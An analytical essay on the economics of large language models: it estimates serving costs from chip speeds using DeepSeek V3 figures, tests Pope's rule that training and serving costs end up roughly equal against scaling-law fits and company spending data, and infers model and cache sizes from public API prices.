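**Memory.** The average output token in DeepSeek's service had 4,989 tokens of context. Reading that much cache takes 106 microseconds of chip time, compared with 74 for the arithmetic. The token's share of the parameter reads adds about 16 more, so the memory side of Pope's model gives 6.8 cents per million tokens. The true figure is higher because DeepSeek keeps a separate copy of the attention parameters on every chip. People who quote only the compute floor leave memory out, which does little harm for short questions. But for V3 with 100,000 tokens of context, the cache reads alone cost about $1.20 per million tokens, nearly 30 times the compute floor.

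**Attention arithmetic.** The chips have to calculate with the cache as well as read it. Pope left this calculation out as "quite small". By Erdil's formula, it takes 4 × layers × attention heads × width of each head × context length FLOP per token. V3 has 61 layers and 128 heads with an effective width of 512, so it needs 16 million FLOP per token of context. At 4,989 tokens that is 80 billion FLOP, slightly more than the 74 billion for the parameters, so leaving it out cuts the estimated compute cost by about half. At 400 tokens it would be less than a tenth of the parameter arithmetic.

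V3 is unusual because its designers compressed the cache and accepted about four times as much attention arithmetic. A more conventional model does less arithmetic but reads more memory. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, whose cache takes about 360 kilobytes per token. With 100,000 tokens of context, reading the cache costs $6.06 per million output tokens.

**Communication between chips.** V3's experts sit on different chips, so in every layer each token's data travels to nine experts (eight chosen by the router and one shared) and back. Zhao and colleagues count about 7,000 numbers per expert, at one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. That is 189,000 bytes per layer, or 11.5 million over 61 layers. Sending this data over a network link of 50 gigabytes per second takes 231 microseconds, three times as long as the parameter arithmetic, and costs 12.8 cents per million tokens.

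For a model that fits on one chip, this term is zero. It is small inside Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, which connects 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second. Zhao and colleagues assume that each chip handles 32 tokens in each of two alternating half-batches. They calculate that communication would then limit V3 to 67 tokens per second for each user on the slower network and about 1,200 in the rack. They call the second figure purely theoretical.

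**Fixed delays.** Starting an operation on a chip takes about 4 microseconds, and starting an exchange between chips takes about 7 more, however little data they exchange. With four exchanges per layer and 61 layers, this adds 2.6 milliseconds to every pass. DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens per second, or one about every 48 milliseconds, so the delay hardly mattered. A service that aims for 200 tokens per second has only 5 milliseconds per token, and the delay would take up half of that.

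**Idle capacity.** A provider pays rent on its chips even when they are idle. DeepSeek used 278 nodes at its daytime peak and moved some of them to research and training at night. If it had kept all 278 for customers around the clock, each token would have cost 23% more. A company whose traffic averages a fifth of its capacity, and which has no other use for its chips, would pay about five times as much per token as it would at full capacity.

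All of these omissions make the estimate too low. The table shows what each of the larger ones costs in DeepSeek's case, calculated separately.

| Cost counted | Cents per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic on active parameters (compute floor) | 4.1 |
| Reading parameters and cache | 6.8 |
| All arithmetic, including attention | 8.6 |
| Communication between chips | 12.8 |
| Reading, arithmetic and communication, with no overlap | 28 |
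| DeepSeek's reported speed, at $2 per chip-hour | 30 |

If the chips did all three jobs at once, communication would be the bottleneck and tokens would cost 12.8 cents. If they did one job at a time, tokens would cost 28 cents. That is very close to the reported figure, but partly by coincidence, since DeepSeek does overlap communication with calculation. It splits each batch in two, so that the chips can calculate for one half while sending data for the other. Other losses, such as imperfect utilisation, must therefore account for much of the gap between 12.8 cents and the reported figure. Some experts also receive more tokens than others, and every chip in the group has to wait for the busiest chip.

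Software also greatly affects the cost. Two months after DeepSeek's disclosure, the team behind the open-source program SGLang reproduced much of its system on 96 H100s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports about 22,300 output tokens per second per node, or 20 cents per million. The test used shorter inputs of 2,000 tokens and kept the chips fully busy, so it should do better than a live service. With an older way of dividing the model among the chips, the same hardware was 5.2 times slower, or about $1.04 per million. The newer method spread the experts over more chips, so each chip stored fewer parameters and had more memory for conversations, which allowed batches four times as large. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) also finds that connecting more nodes raises the output of each one.

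### Epoch AI's fuller model

Erdil's model for Epoch AI puts most of these terms back. He starts with the same two limits as Pope, for a single chip. He then spreads the language model over several chips, which divides the reading and the arithmetic among them but adds a delay each time they exchange results. The delay grows with the number of chips, so beyond a certain point adding more makes the language model slower, regardless of budget.

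For models that use all their parameters for every token, this simple version implies that the shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the square root of the parameter count. Erdil checks the rule against measurements that Pope and colleagues made at Google in 2022 on three sizes of its PaLM model. The best times per token were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Scaling up from the smallest model's time, the rule gives 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two.

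The full version adds:

- attention arithmetic and cache reads
- experts, including the correction for small batches
- the bandwidth of the links between chips
- more exact communication delays, taken from Nvidia's own software
- the time needed to start each operation
- the shortfall from rated speeds, by assuming that chips sustain 70% of their arithmetic speed and 75% of their memory bandwidth

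A computer then tries many batch sizes, numbers of chips and ways of dividing the model, and keeps the cheapest arrangement for each speed, which gives a curve of cost against speed. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Inference economics of language models*, the main obstacle to fast service is the fixed delay in communication between chips, more than the amount of data they send. With one common protocol, eight H100s need 30 microseconds to combine their results, even for a single byte.

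Erdil compares the model with speeds and prices that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis collected in 2024. The fastest provider on Nvidia chips served Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, at about 400 tokens per second for 20 cents per million tokens, and the larger Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second for 90 cents per million. He judges that both speeds were within a factor of 2 of what the simple version allows, and that the prices were less than twice the cost of renting the chips. For the small model, a factor of 2 is slightly too low if cost is no object, since the simple version's top speed is 966 tokens per second, 2.4 times the observed speed.

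The full version at first did not fit Llama 3 70B, because the leading provider was faster at its price than the cost model predicted was possible, even with compressed parameters. Erdil concludes that the provider was probably using speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. Adding this to the cost model roughly doubled the predicted speed at a given cost and made it fit the data. The explanation is plausible because the technique is popular, but he inferred it from the mismatch and did not confirm it with the provider.

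To predict where on the curve a provider will operate, Erdil also needs to know how much customers will pay for speed. He assumes that a token's value rises as a power of speed, and finds that the exponent has to be about 3 to fit the 2024 data, though the table of predicted prices uses 4. He says he did not fit the model to data or adjust it with "fudge factors". That is fair for the curve but not for the predicted operating points, which depend on the exponent.

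For DeepSeek V3, Erdil's model predicts an operating point of 116 tokens per second at $1.10 per million tokens, using 54 chips and a batch size of 247. DeepSeek's own service cost about a quarter as much but was less than a fifth as fast, so the two prices are for different products. Erdil also assumes that chips can't calculate while they communicate, although DeepSeek's engineers had made them do both at once, so his model can overestimate costs. The simpler roofline model assumes perfect overlap and tends to underestimate them.

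### Lower bounds and best guesses

"At least 4 cents" is true of a service that costs 30 cents, and would still be true if it cost $3. A lower bound like this can refute a claim that the same model costs 1 cent per million tokens on the same chips, but it can't support a claim that the model costs about 4 cents. Adding an error factor would also be wrong, because it would imply that the true cost could be below the bound.

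The 4 cents is a lower bound for only one way of running the model, and a provider may have found a cheaper one. DeepSeek does most of the parameter arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's rated speed is twice as high, so the strict floor for its service is nearer 2 cents. (ezyang, in *Memory*, calls the full doubling optimistic for this generation of chips, because rescaling the numbers uses up part of the gain.) Speculative decoding lowers the memory cost by producing several tokens each time the chips read the parameters. Pope's formula for memory time also overstates the cost of small batches, because it assumes that the chips read every expert.

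Engineers use rooflines mainly to diagnose problems in a system. ezyang's *DeepSeek-V3*, from a series on training V3, starts from the "speed of light", meaning the best performance the hardware could deliver, and aims to add corrections until its estimates predict how an actual run would behave. For memory, the ideal is fairly close to reality. After the parameters and intermediate results are fitted onto chips with 80 gibibytes each, about 18 gibibytes per chip remain for everything the calculation omits. If a training run still exceeds its memory, the engineer knows to look for a mistake. Speed is harder to predict because it depends on how thousands of chips communicate, whereas memory use can be simulated on a single chip.

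The gap between ideal and real speed also varies too much to correct with one constant. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports measured speeds of up to 1,376 tokens per second per H100, counting input and output together. If every user is to receive 50 tokens per second, the speed drops to 74, and a million tokens cost $4.38. The H200 has the same rated arithmetic speed and rents for about the same price, so its compute floor is nearly identical. Yet SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 tokens per second per H200 at the same speed per user, for 34 cents per million. A likely reason is memory capacity, which Pope's time equations omit. At one byte per parameter, the model fills 671 gigabytes, which fits on eight H200s. Eight H100s hold only 640 gigabytes, so the model has to span two nodes with a slower connection between them.

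The gap can also change within weeks. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* (2026) describes how programmers raised the output of an AMD chip on a newer DeepSeek model from 20 to 2,256 tokens per second in 26 days, without changing the hardware. An outsider still using the first day's measurement a month later would have overestimated the chip's cost per token about a hundredfold.

An outsider can turn a floor into a best guess by multiplying it by the ratio of real to ideal cost in a similar case. This ratio was about 5 in the SGLang team's test and 7 in DeepSeek's service, but 25 with the older way of dividing the model. For Pope's guess of 100 billion active parameters, the compute floor is 11 cents per million tokens. If the company serves its model about as efficiently as DeepSeek did, on similar chips and with conversations of similar length, the best guess is about 80 cents.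 If the parameter count and the ratio could each be off by a factor of 3, the square-root rule gives a combined error factor of 4.7, or a range from 17 cents to $3.80.

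## Setting competing costs equal to find an unknown

An outsider can roughly estimate serving costs from published chip speeds, but no data sheet shows how much text a company trained its model on. Pope worked that out indirectly. A developer can spend more on training to save on serving, by training a small model on more text until it is as good as a larger one that would be more expensive to serve. If companies choose the cheapest combination of training and serving, and if the two costs are about equal there, an outsider can infer the training cost from the serving cost, and the amount of text from the training cost.

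### The equal-cost rule

Shops face the same kind of choice when they order stock, because larger orders need more storage but fewer deliveries. Suppose storage costs are proportional to the order size x and delivery costs are inversely proportional to it. In suitable units the total is x + 1/x, which is lowest at x = 1, where both costs equal 1.

Pope told Patel that for many curves "the minimum tends to be where the costs are equalized". Pope called this a heuristic, gave x + 1/x and eˣ + e⁻ˣ as examples, and added that power laws tend to behave the same way. For power laws this is only roughly true. Take

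total = A xᵃ + B x⁻ᵇ

Raising x by 1% raises the first cost by about a% and lowers the second by about b%. At the minimum the two changes cancel, so

rising cost ÷ falling cost = b ÷ a

When the total cost is at its minimum, the two costs are equal only if their exponents match in size. In x² + 1/x, for example, the falling cost is twice the rising one at the minimum. But the costs differ tenfold only if the exponents do, so the rule usually gives the right order of magnitude.

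Fixed costs don't belong in the equation. If the shop also pays a fixed rent of 10 for its storeroom, the best order size stays the same, but storage now costs 11 times as much as delivery.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* applies the same reasoning to AI companies. Suppose a company spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on serving, and that ten times as much training would let it serve equally good answers with a tenth of the compute. Spending 10 on each would then cut its total from 101 to 20. If ten times as much training cut serving compute a hundredfold, the best split would be two-thirds training and one-third serving. The trade-off would have to be very lopsided for the best amounts to differ by more than a factor of ten, and Epoch AI found no evidence of that. For overtraining in particular, it cites an estimate that up to 1.2 orders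 of magnitude more training compute can save 0.7 orders of magnitude in serving. If we treat that rate as constant, serving should use 1.7 times as much compute as training.

The rule describes the cheapest choice, however, and a company can stray a long way from it at little expense. For x + 1/x:

| Distance from the best x | Larger cost ÷ smaller cost | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 2.25 | 8% |
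| Factor of 2 | 4 | 25% |
| Factor of 3 | 9 | 67% |
| Factor of 10 | 100 | 405% |

This helps the company but makes it harder for anyone else to infer what it did. A company short of chips or in a hurry to launch might well accept a total cost 25% above the minimum, and it could then be spending four times as much on either activity as on the other.

### The Chinchilla recommendation

Pope wanted to know how far companies now exceed a well-known recommendation about training data. The recommendation comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) and is named after Chinchilla, the model built to test it.

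"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" examines how a developer with a fixed number of FLOP should divide them between a larger model and more text. For the same budget, a model twice the size can process only half as much text. The experiments covered more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and recorded each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token.

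They then estimated the best model size in three ways. They identified the run with the lowest loss for each amount of compute, varied the model size within each of nine fixed compute budgets, and fitted a formula to the final losses of all the runs. By all three methods, developers should increase model size and training text in roughly equal proportions. Earlier researchers had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute budget build a model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers had scaled their models in roughly this way. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

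Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, but scored 67.6% on a broad test of exam-style questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues project that the best ratio stays between about 20 and 22 for models of up to 10 trillion parameters. People usually summarize the result as "twenty tokens per parameter."

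The recommendation gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards, a limitation that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also stresses. A developer with many customers should therefore exceed the recommendation. Engineers call the result an overtrained model, although the extra training is deliberate and improves the model.

### From traffic to training data

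Pope divided the cost of a model into three parts. Pretraining is the stage in which the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that succeed. Serving comes last. Pope counted the cost of each in FLOP:

- **Pretraining:** 6 × active parameters × pretraining tokens
- **Reinforcement learning:** 2 to 6 × active parameters × tokens generated ÷ relative efficiency
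- **Serving:** 2 × active parameters × tokens served ÷ relative efficiency

The figure for reinforcement learning is a range because developers don't train the model on every attempt it generates. Relative efficiency is included because chips usually achieve lower utilisation in decode than in training. Pope guessed that decode utilisation is 30% of training utilisation. That fits DeepSeek's service, which produced output at about 14% of its chips' rated speed, if training runs reach about 50%.

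Pope assumed that companies spend a third on each part. Patel suggested half on serving and a quarter on each of the others, and Pope said that this was equally valid and made little difference. The number of active parameters appears in all three costs, so it cancels. Setting pretraining equal to serving gives

pretraining tokens = (2 ÷ 6) × tokens served ÷ 0.3 ≈ 1.1 × tokens served

On the blackboard, Pope first multiplied by the 30% instead of dividing by it, which made pretraining data a tenth of the tokens served. This mistake would have made the final answer 11 times too small, and nothing about that answer would have looked wrong. Pope caught it a few minutes later by asking whether inefficiency should raise or lower the cost. Inefficient work costs more, so the calculation should divide by the 30%.

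With the correction, the estimated numbers of pretraining tokens, served tokens and tokens generated in reinforcement learning are about equal, "within factors that we're not able to reason about".

Pope then guessed that a large company serves about 500 million tokens per second. Since the company offers several models, Pope assigned a tenth of that traffic, or 50 million tokens per second, to one of them. Over two months in service, that comes to about 260 trillion tokens, which Pope rounded to 200 trillion. The amount of pretraining data should then also be about 200 trillion tokens. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the Chinchilla recommendation is 2 trillion tokens, so Pope concluded that frontier models are overtrained by a factor of about a hundred.

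### What the factor of a hundred can bear

Hardly any of these inputs came from a published source. The error factors below are judgements.

| Input | Pope's value | Basis | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total traffic | 500 million tokens per second | Guess | 3 |
| One model's share | A tenth | Guess | 2 |
| Time in service | Two months | Guess | 2 |
| Cost of a served token relative to a pretraining token | About 1 | FLOP count and a guessed efficiency | 2 |
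| Serving cost ÷ pretraining cost | 1 | Equal-cost rule | 3 |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | Guess | 3 |
| Chinchilla tokens per parameter | 20 | Experiments on smaller models | 2 |

If the errors are independent, the square-root rule gives a combined error factor of about 10, so Pope's estimate of 100 could be anything from 10 to 1,000. That range is precise enough to conclude that companies train their models on much more text than Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, but too wide to distinguish a factor of 100 from 30 or 300.

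The estimate of 200 trillion training tokens is slightly better, with an error factor of about 7, because it doesn't depend on the last two inputs. During the lecture, Patel mentioned having heard a figure of 150 trillion but admitted it was "not well-cited". The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because an estimate with an error factor of 7 lands that close to the truth only about one time in five, and whoever started the rumour may have done a similar calculation.

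*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens. That is 94 times the Chinchilla recommendation for the model with 8 billion parameters and 11 times for the one with 70 billion. So a hundredfold excess is technically feasible, at least for a small model. This is weaker evidence about the largest models, because Meta used the same text for both sizes.

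The parameter counts are also not directly comparable, because every parameter in Hoffmann and colleagues' models was active for every token, whereas Pope counted only the active ones. A model with DeepSeek V3's proportions has 18 times as many total parameters as active ones, and counting them all would reduce the figure of 100 to between 5 and 6. Parameters that are inactive for one token still learn from others, so the right count for this purpose probably lies between the two.

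Companies also have to choose a model's size before they know how many people will use it. Pope pointed out that a new model may not be good enough to attract customers, in which case the developer throws it away. A cautious developer would therefore plan for less traffic than a successful model receives, and train on less text.

### Checking the rule against scaling laws

Pope conceded that proving the equal-cost rule for training and serving "would require looking at the scaling laws and fitting these weird exponents". The check takes only a few lines. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their losses is

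loss = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks with more text.

A developer who wants a certain loss and expects to serve T tokens has to minimise the total number of FLOP, N(6D + 2T). Suppose they make the model 1% larger. Training and serving each cost 1% more. The larger model reduces the loss in proportion to αAN^(−α), so the developer can use less text. A 1% cut in text raises the loss in proportion to βBD^(−β), so they can cut the text by R%, where

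R = αAN^(−α) ÷ βBD^(−β)

This lowers the cost of training by R%. At the cheapest size the extra cost and the saving cancel, so training + serving = R × training, and

serving cost ÷ training cost = R − 1

The right-hand side depends on how much traffic the developer expects. A developer who expects no customers should choose R = 1, the Chinchilla recommendation. As expected traffic grows, the best model becomes smaller and its training longer, so R rises and serving takes a larger share of the total cost. The two costs are equal only when R = 2.

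The answer for Pope's model therefore depends on the coefficients, and the original ones are flawed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, then fitted the formula again. Their coefficients were significantly different. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the hundreds of billions. Their program had also stopped searching for the best fit too early, which one of the original lead authors later confirmed.

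Sardana and colleagues fitted the formula a third time, to 47 of their own models, some of which were trained for much longer. The table applies each set of coefficients to a model with 100 billion parameters. In the last column, a served token costs as much as a training token, as Pope assumed.

| Coefficients | Best serving ÷ training ratio with 200 trillion training tokens | Best number of training tokens for 200 trillion served |
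|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 1.2 | 180 trillion |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6 | 150 trillion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 4.6 | 70 trillion |
| Sardana and colleagues, all runs | 4.1 | 70 trillion |

The rounded original coefficients, which make the equal-cost rule look nearly exact, are the least trustworthy of the four sets. Even unrounded, they imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter for training alone, which contradicts both Chinchilla itself and the other two methods in the same work. Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients give about 20, the number Pope used. With their coefficients, training and serving costs are equal only at about 12 trillion training tokens, or six times the Chinchilla recommendation. A company that expects to serve 200 trillion tokens should train on about 70 trillion, overtraining the model by a factor of 35.

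Including reinforcement learning narrows the gap. A larger model makes every generated token more expensive, so if the number of these tokens is fixed, their cost should be grouped with the cost of serving. Pope's equal thirds then imply a ratio of 2, and the best amount of training text, calculated with Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients, rises to about 110 trillion tokens. In either case, Pope's shortcut is within a factor of 3 of the full calculation.

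Total cost also changes little near its minimum here. In the case with 70 trillion training tokens, using twice or half as much text, while changing the model's size to keep the loss the same, raises the total cost by only about 8%. Using three times or a third as much raises it by about 20%. Even someone who knew the traffic and every coefficient exactly could not tell whether a company whose total cost was 20% above the minimum had used 23 trillion tokens or 210 trillion.

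These calculations extend the formula far beyond the experiments behind it. Pope's figures are about six times the largest model (16 billion parameters) and 400 times the longest runs (500 billion tokens) in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. Sardana and colleagues tested the ratio of tokens to parameters more directly. They found that models kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, well past the 2,000 in Pope's estimate, but only their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, went beyond 1,000. They also found that formulas fitted to ordinary runs exaggerate the benefit of very long ones. But their own fit implies an implausibly low optimum for a model of 100 billion parameters, about two tokens per parameter when only training is counted.

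Sardana and colleagues mainly wanted to calculate the best model for a given amount of traffic. In one of their examples, a developer needs the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 13 billion parameters and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on more text instead reduces total compute by 17%. Their figures imply that serving this smaller model takes about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP and training it takes about 5.5 × 10²², so at this lower level of traffic the best choice uses about half as much compute for serving as for training.

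They also show that counting FLOP can be misleading. For 2 trillion served tokens, a Chinchilla-style model with 70 billion parameters needs only 1.3% more FLOP than the best alternative of equal quality. But it costs 36% more than the cheapest alternative, because they assume that chips achieve 50% utilisation in training and only 1% when generating output. The 1% is very pessimistic for a large service today, since DeepSeek achieves more than ten times that, but Pope was right to include efficiency in the calculation.

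### How companies actually divide their compute

Pope's three parts leave out experiments. Before a company trains the model it will release, it tries out ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the runs that produced released models took up 9.6% of the research and development budget at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

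Combining these shares with the companies' serving costs gives a three-way split. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2024 compute spending at $5 billion for research and development and $1.8 billion for serving. According to Epoch AI's reading of their stock-market filings, MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development and $38 million on serving over nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million over six. The fourth row comes from Patel's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, a 2026 interview with Dylan Patel (no relation), founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis.

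| Company | Experiments and other research | Final training runs | Serving | Serving ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 66% | 7% | 26% | 3.8 |
| MiniMax, 2025 | 61% | 18% | 21% | 1.2 |
| Z.ai, 2025 | 84% | 12% | 5% | 0.4 |
| A leading company, by Dylan Patel's account | 50% | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| Pope's equal thirds | 0% | 67% | 33% | 0.5 |

Final runs include both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so Pope's prediction for them is two-thirds.

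The evidence varies in quality. The Chinese companies' totals come from their filings, but the OpenAI figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included a projection for the last quarter. The OpenAI figures also presumably exclude what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of most of the final runs from FLOP, utilisation and rental price, using the same kind of formula that outsiders use elsewhere. Dylan Patel gave round numbers in conversation.

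Even so, Pope's prediction for final runs is clearly too high, by a factor of about 4 to 9. The prediction for serving is much better, within a factor of 1.6 of the figures for OpenAI, MiniMax and Dylan Patel's leading company. Anthropic's reported figures for 2025 also put serving at 40%. The prediction is far off only for Z.ai, which had few paying customers. But Pope's reasoning doesn't explain why the rule succeeded, because most of the remaining money went to experiments that the calculation omits.

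An outsider who knows a company's serving bill can therefore multiply it by three to get a fair estimate of its total compute spending. Using the same split into thirds to infer the amount of training data is riskier. If a company instead spends four times as much on serving as on final runs, and half the cost of those runs is pretraining, then pretraining costs an eighth as much as serving. With Pope's traffic figure, that ratio gives 25 trillion training tokens, about 12 times the Chinchilla recommendation.

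Dylan Patel also gave a figure that fits Pope's estimate better. He said that pretraining Anthropic's Mythos model took less than 200 megawatts for about two months. If each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts, which is typical of the H100 generation, 200 megawatts can power about 140,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, they would do 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two months. Pope's model, with 100 billion active parameters and 200 trillion tokens, would need 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is well below that limit. However, this tests only the product of parameters and tokens. A model four times as large, trained on a quarter of the text, would need the same compute, but its overtraining factor would be 6 instead of 100.

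Annual spending is also an imperfect test of the equal-cost rule, because the rule concerns one model over its lifetime. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Patel a simplified example in February 2026. A model costs $1 billion to train one year and $1 billion to serve the next, when the company also spends $10 billion training its successor. Each model may follow the rule exactly, but in the second year the company spends ten times as much on training as on serving. Real compute budgets are also growing fast. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Correcting for growth would raise all the ratios in the last column, bringing Z.ai's closer to 1 and moving OpenAI's further away.

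Companies also don't set the split freely. Amodei explained that a company buys its compute in advance, and demand then determines how much is left for research. Amodei's argument for a roughly even split was that returns to research diminish, so a company should spend a substantial fraction on it, "not 5%, not 95%". The 50% figure was a simplification, not Anthropic's target. Dylan Patel expects the leading companies to keep moving compute from serving to research, because they value a better model more than the revenue they give up. If that happens, even the one-third for serving will become too high.

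## Working back from public prices to hidden quantities

Google charges $12 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. An analyst can try to estimate the model's size from a price like that by running the cost formulas backwards. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem, because the task is to find what produced a known result.

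The trouble is that several quantities lie behind each price:

price = compute floor × ratio of real to ideal cost × markup

The compute floor is 11 cents per million tokens for a model with 100 billion active parameters, and it rises in proportion to the number of active parameters. Suppose Google's real costs are 7 times the floor, as DeepSeek's were, and it charges twice what it spends. Then a price of $12 per million tokens implies about 770 billion active parameters. If the real costs are instead 25 times the floor, as with the older software that the SGLang team tested, and Google charges ten times what it spends, the same price implies 43 billion. Both estimates are consistent with the price. The markup also depends on strategy, since a company may sell cheaply to win customers or charge more because it is short of chips.

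Speed also gives some information about a model's size, because large models usually take longer to produce each token. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* uses speed and price together to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o has about 200 billion total parameters, a figure that "could easily be off by a factor of 2". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran at about 60 tokens per second and cost $15 per million output tokens. Epoch AI thought that, with a very efficient setup, that speed and price might be enough to serve even the much larger original GPT-4 at breakeven. But it assumed that Anthropic charged well above cost, and settled on 400 billion parameters. A different assumption about the markup would have given a different estimate. Speed is also partly the company's choice, and Anthropic, for example, sells Fable 5.2 at two speeds.

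### Pope's cache estimate

Patel asked Pope why Gemini 3.1 costs 50% more above 200,000 tokens of context. Pope answered with the timing equations for decode, in which a longer context increases the time spent reading the KV cache but not the time spent on arithmetic. The cost therefore stays flat until reading the cache takes as long as the arithmetic, and then climbs. Pope reasoned that a company wanting to stay profitable at every context length would raise its price somewhere near that point.

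If the crossing is at exactly 200,000 tokens, and the time for reading parameters is negligible, then

cache bytes per token = active parameters ÷ (300 × context length)

The 300 is the ratio of chip speed to memory bandwidth that Pope also used to find the break-even batch. For 100 billion active parameters, the result is 10¹¹ ÷ (300 × 200,000), or about 1,700 bytes.

Pope then checked whether anyone could build such a model. For each token, attention stores two lists of numbers per "KV head", and a typical design might have eight heads with 128 numbers in each list. That makes 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers, or about two kilobytes at one byte each. The total is this small only if all the layers share one set of these numbers, as in a design described by the chatbot company Character.AI. Pope called the result plausible, "if maybe a little bit small".

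The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Pope's assumption | Alternative | Cache bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion active parameters | 300 billion | 5,000 |
| Crossing at 200,000 tokens | 50,000 | 6,700 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 16-bit | 3,300 |
| One new token per reading of the cache | Three, with speculative decoding | 5,000 |
| No time spent reading parameters | Half of all reading time | 830 |
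| Chip ratio of 300 | 225, as on Amazon's Trainium 2 | 2,200 |

(Pope did not specify 8-bit arithmetic, but the formula omits the two FLOP per parameter, so the result is right only at that precision.) All of the alternatives are plausible, and the first four together would raise the estimate 72-fold, to 120,000 bytes.

The price list is a bigger problem for the method. Patel's 50% applies only to output, which rises from $12 to $18, while the price of input doubles from $2 to $4. In Pope's model, arithmetic limits prefill, so the cost of an input token should hardly depend on context length, yet Google's surcharge is largest on input. Google also bills every token in a long request at the higher rate, including the first 200,000, although the cost rises gradually with context length.

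The size of the surcharge doesn't fit either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* page lists the same multipliers, twice the price for input and 1.5 times for output, for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens. If the crossing were at 272,000, an output token at the model's limit of 1.05 million tokens would cost almost four times as much to generate as one at the threshold, but OpenAI charges only 1.5 times as much.

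Companies also seem to reuse these multipliers out of convention. OpenAI applies them to all three of its GPT-6 models, whose input prices run from 10 cents to $10 per million tokens. An August 2026 version of Google Cloud's price list shows the same threshold and multipliers for Gemini 2.5 Pro as for 3.1 Pro, but no surcharge for the cheaper Flash models. Google's tables for Gemini 4 have no long-context price.

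AI Productivity's *Anthropic Drops Long-Context Pricing* reports that Anthropic used to charge roughly twice as much for input and 1.5 times as much for output above 200,000 tokens on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Willison (2026) noted the end of the surcharge on March 13, 2026. Since then, a request of 900,000 tokens has cost the same per token as one of 9,000, according to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. By Pope's reasoning, the crossing must have moved from 200,000 tokens to at least a million, which would shrink the inferred cache to a fifth of its earlier size or less. But the size of a model's cache depends largely on the model's design, and these were the same two models. Anthropic may have found cheaper ways to serve them or simply changed its prices.

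### A rule drawn from open models

A mid-2026 post on the forum LessWrong, about the costs of very large models, estimates cache size without using prices. The cache carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the post suggests that its size per token should be a few times the width of the model, meaning the length of the list of numbers that represents a token inside it. Width grows roughly with the square root of the number of active parameters. The post takes the constant from open-weight models, whose designs are public:

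cache bytes per token = 0.2 × √(active parameters)

For 100 billion active parameters this gives about 63,000 bytes, 38 times Pope's figure.

The next table compares both formulas with open models. The figures come from the post, except those for DeepSeek V3, which the post doesn't include. The last column uses Pope's formula with a crossing at 200,000 tokens.

| Model | Active parameters | Actual cache, bytes per token | Actual ÷ square-root rule | Actual ÷ Pope's formula |
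|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 260,000 | 2.0 | 39 |
| Inkling | 41 billion | 45,000 | 1.1 | 66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 21,000 to 34,000 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 41 to 66 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 70,000 | 1.8 | 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 5,000 | 0.1 | 6 |

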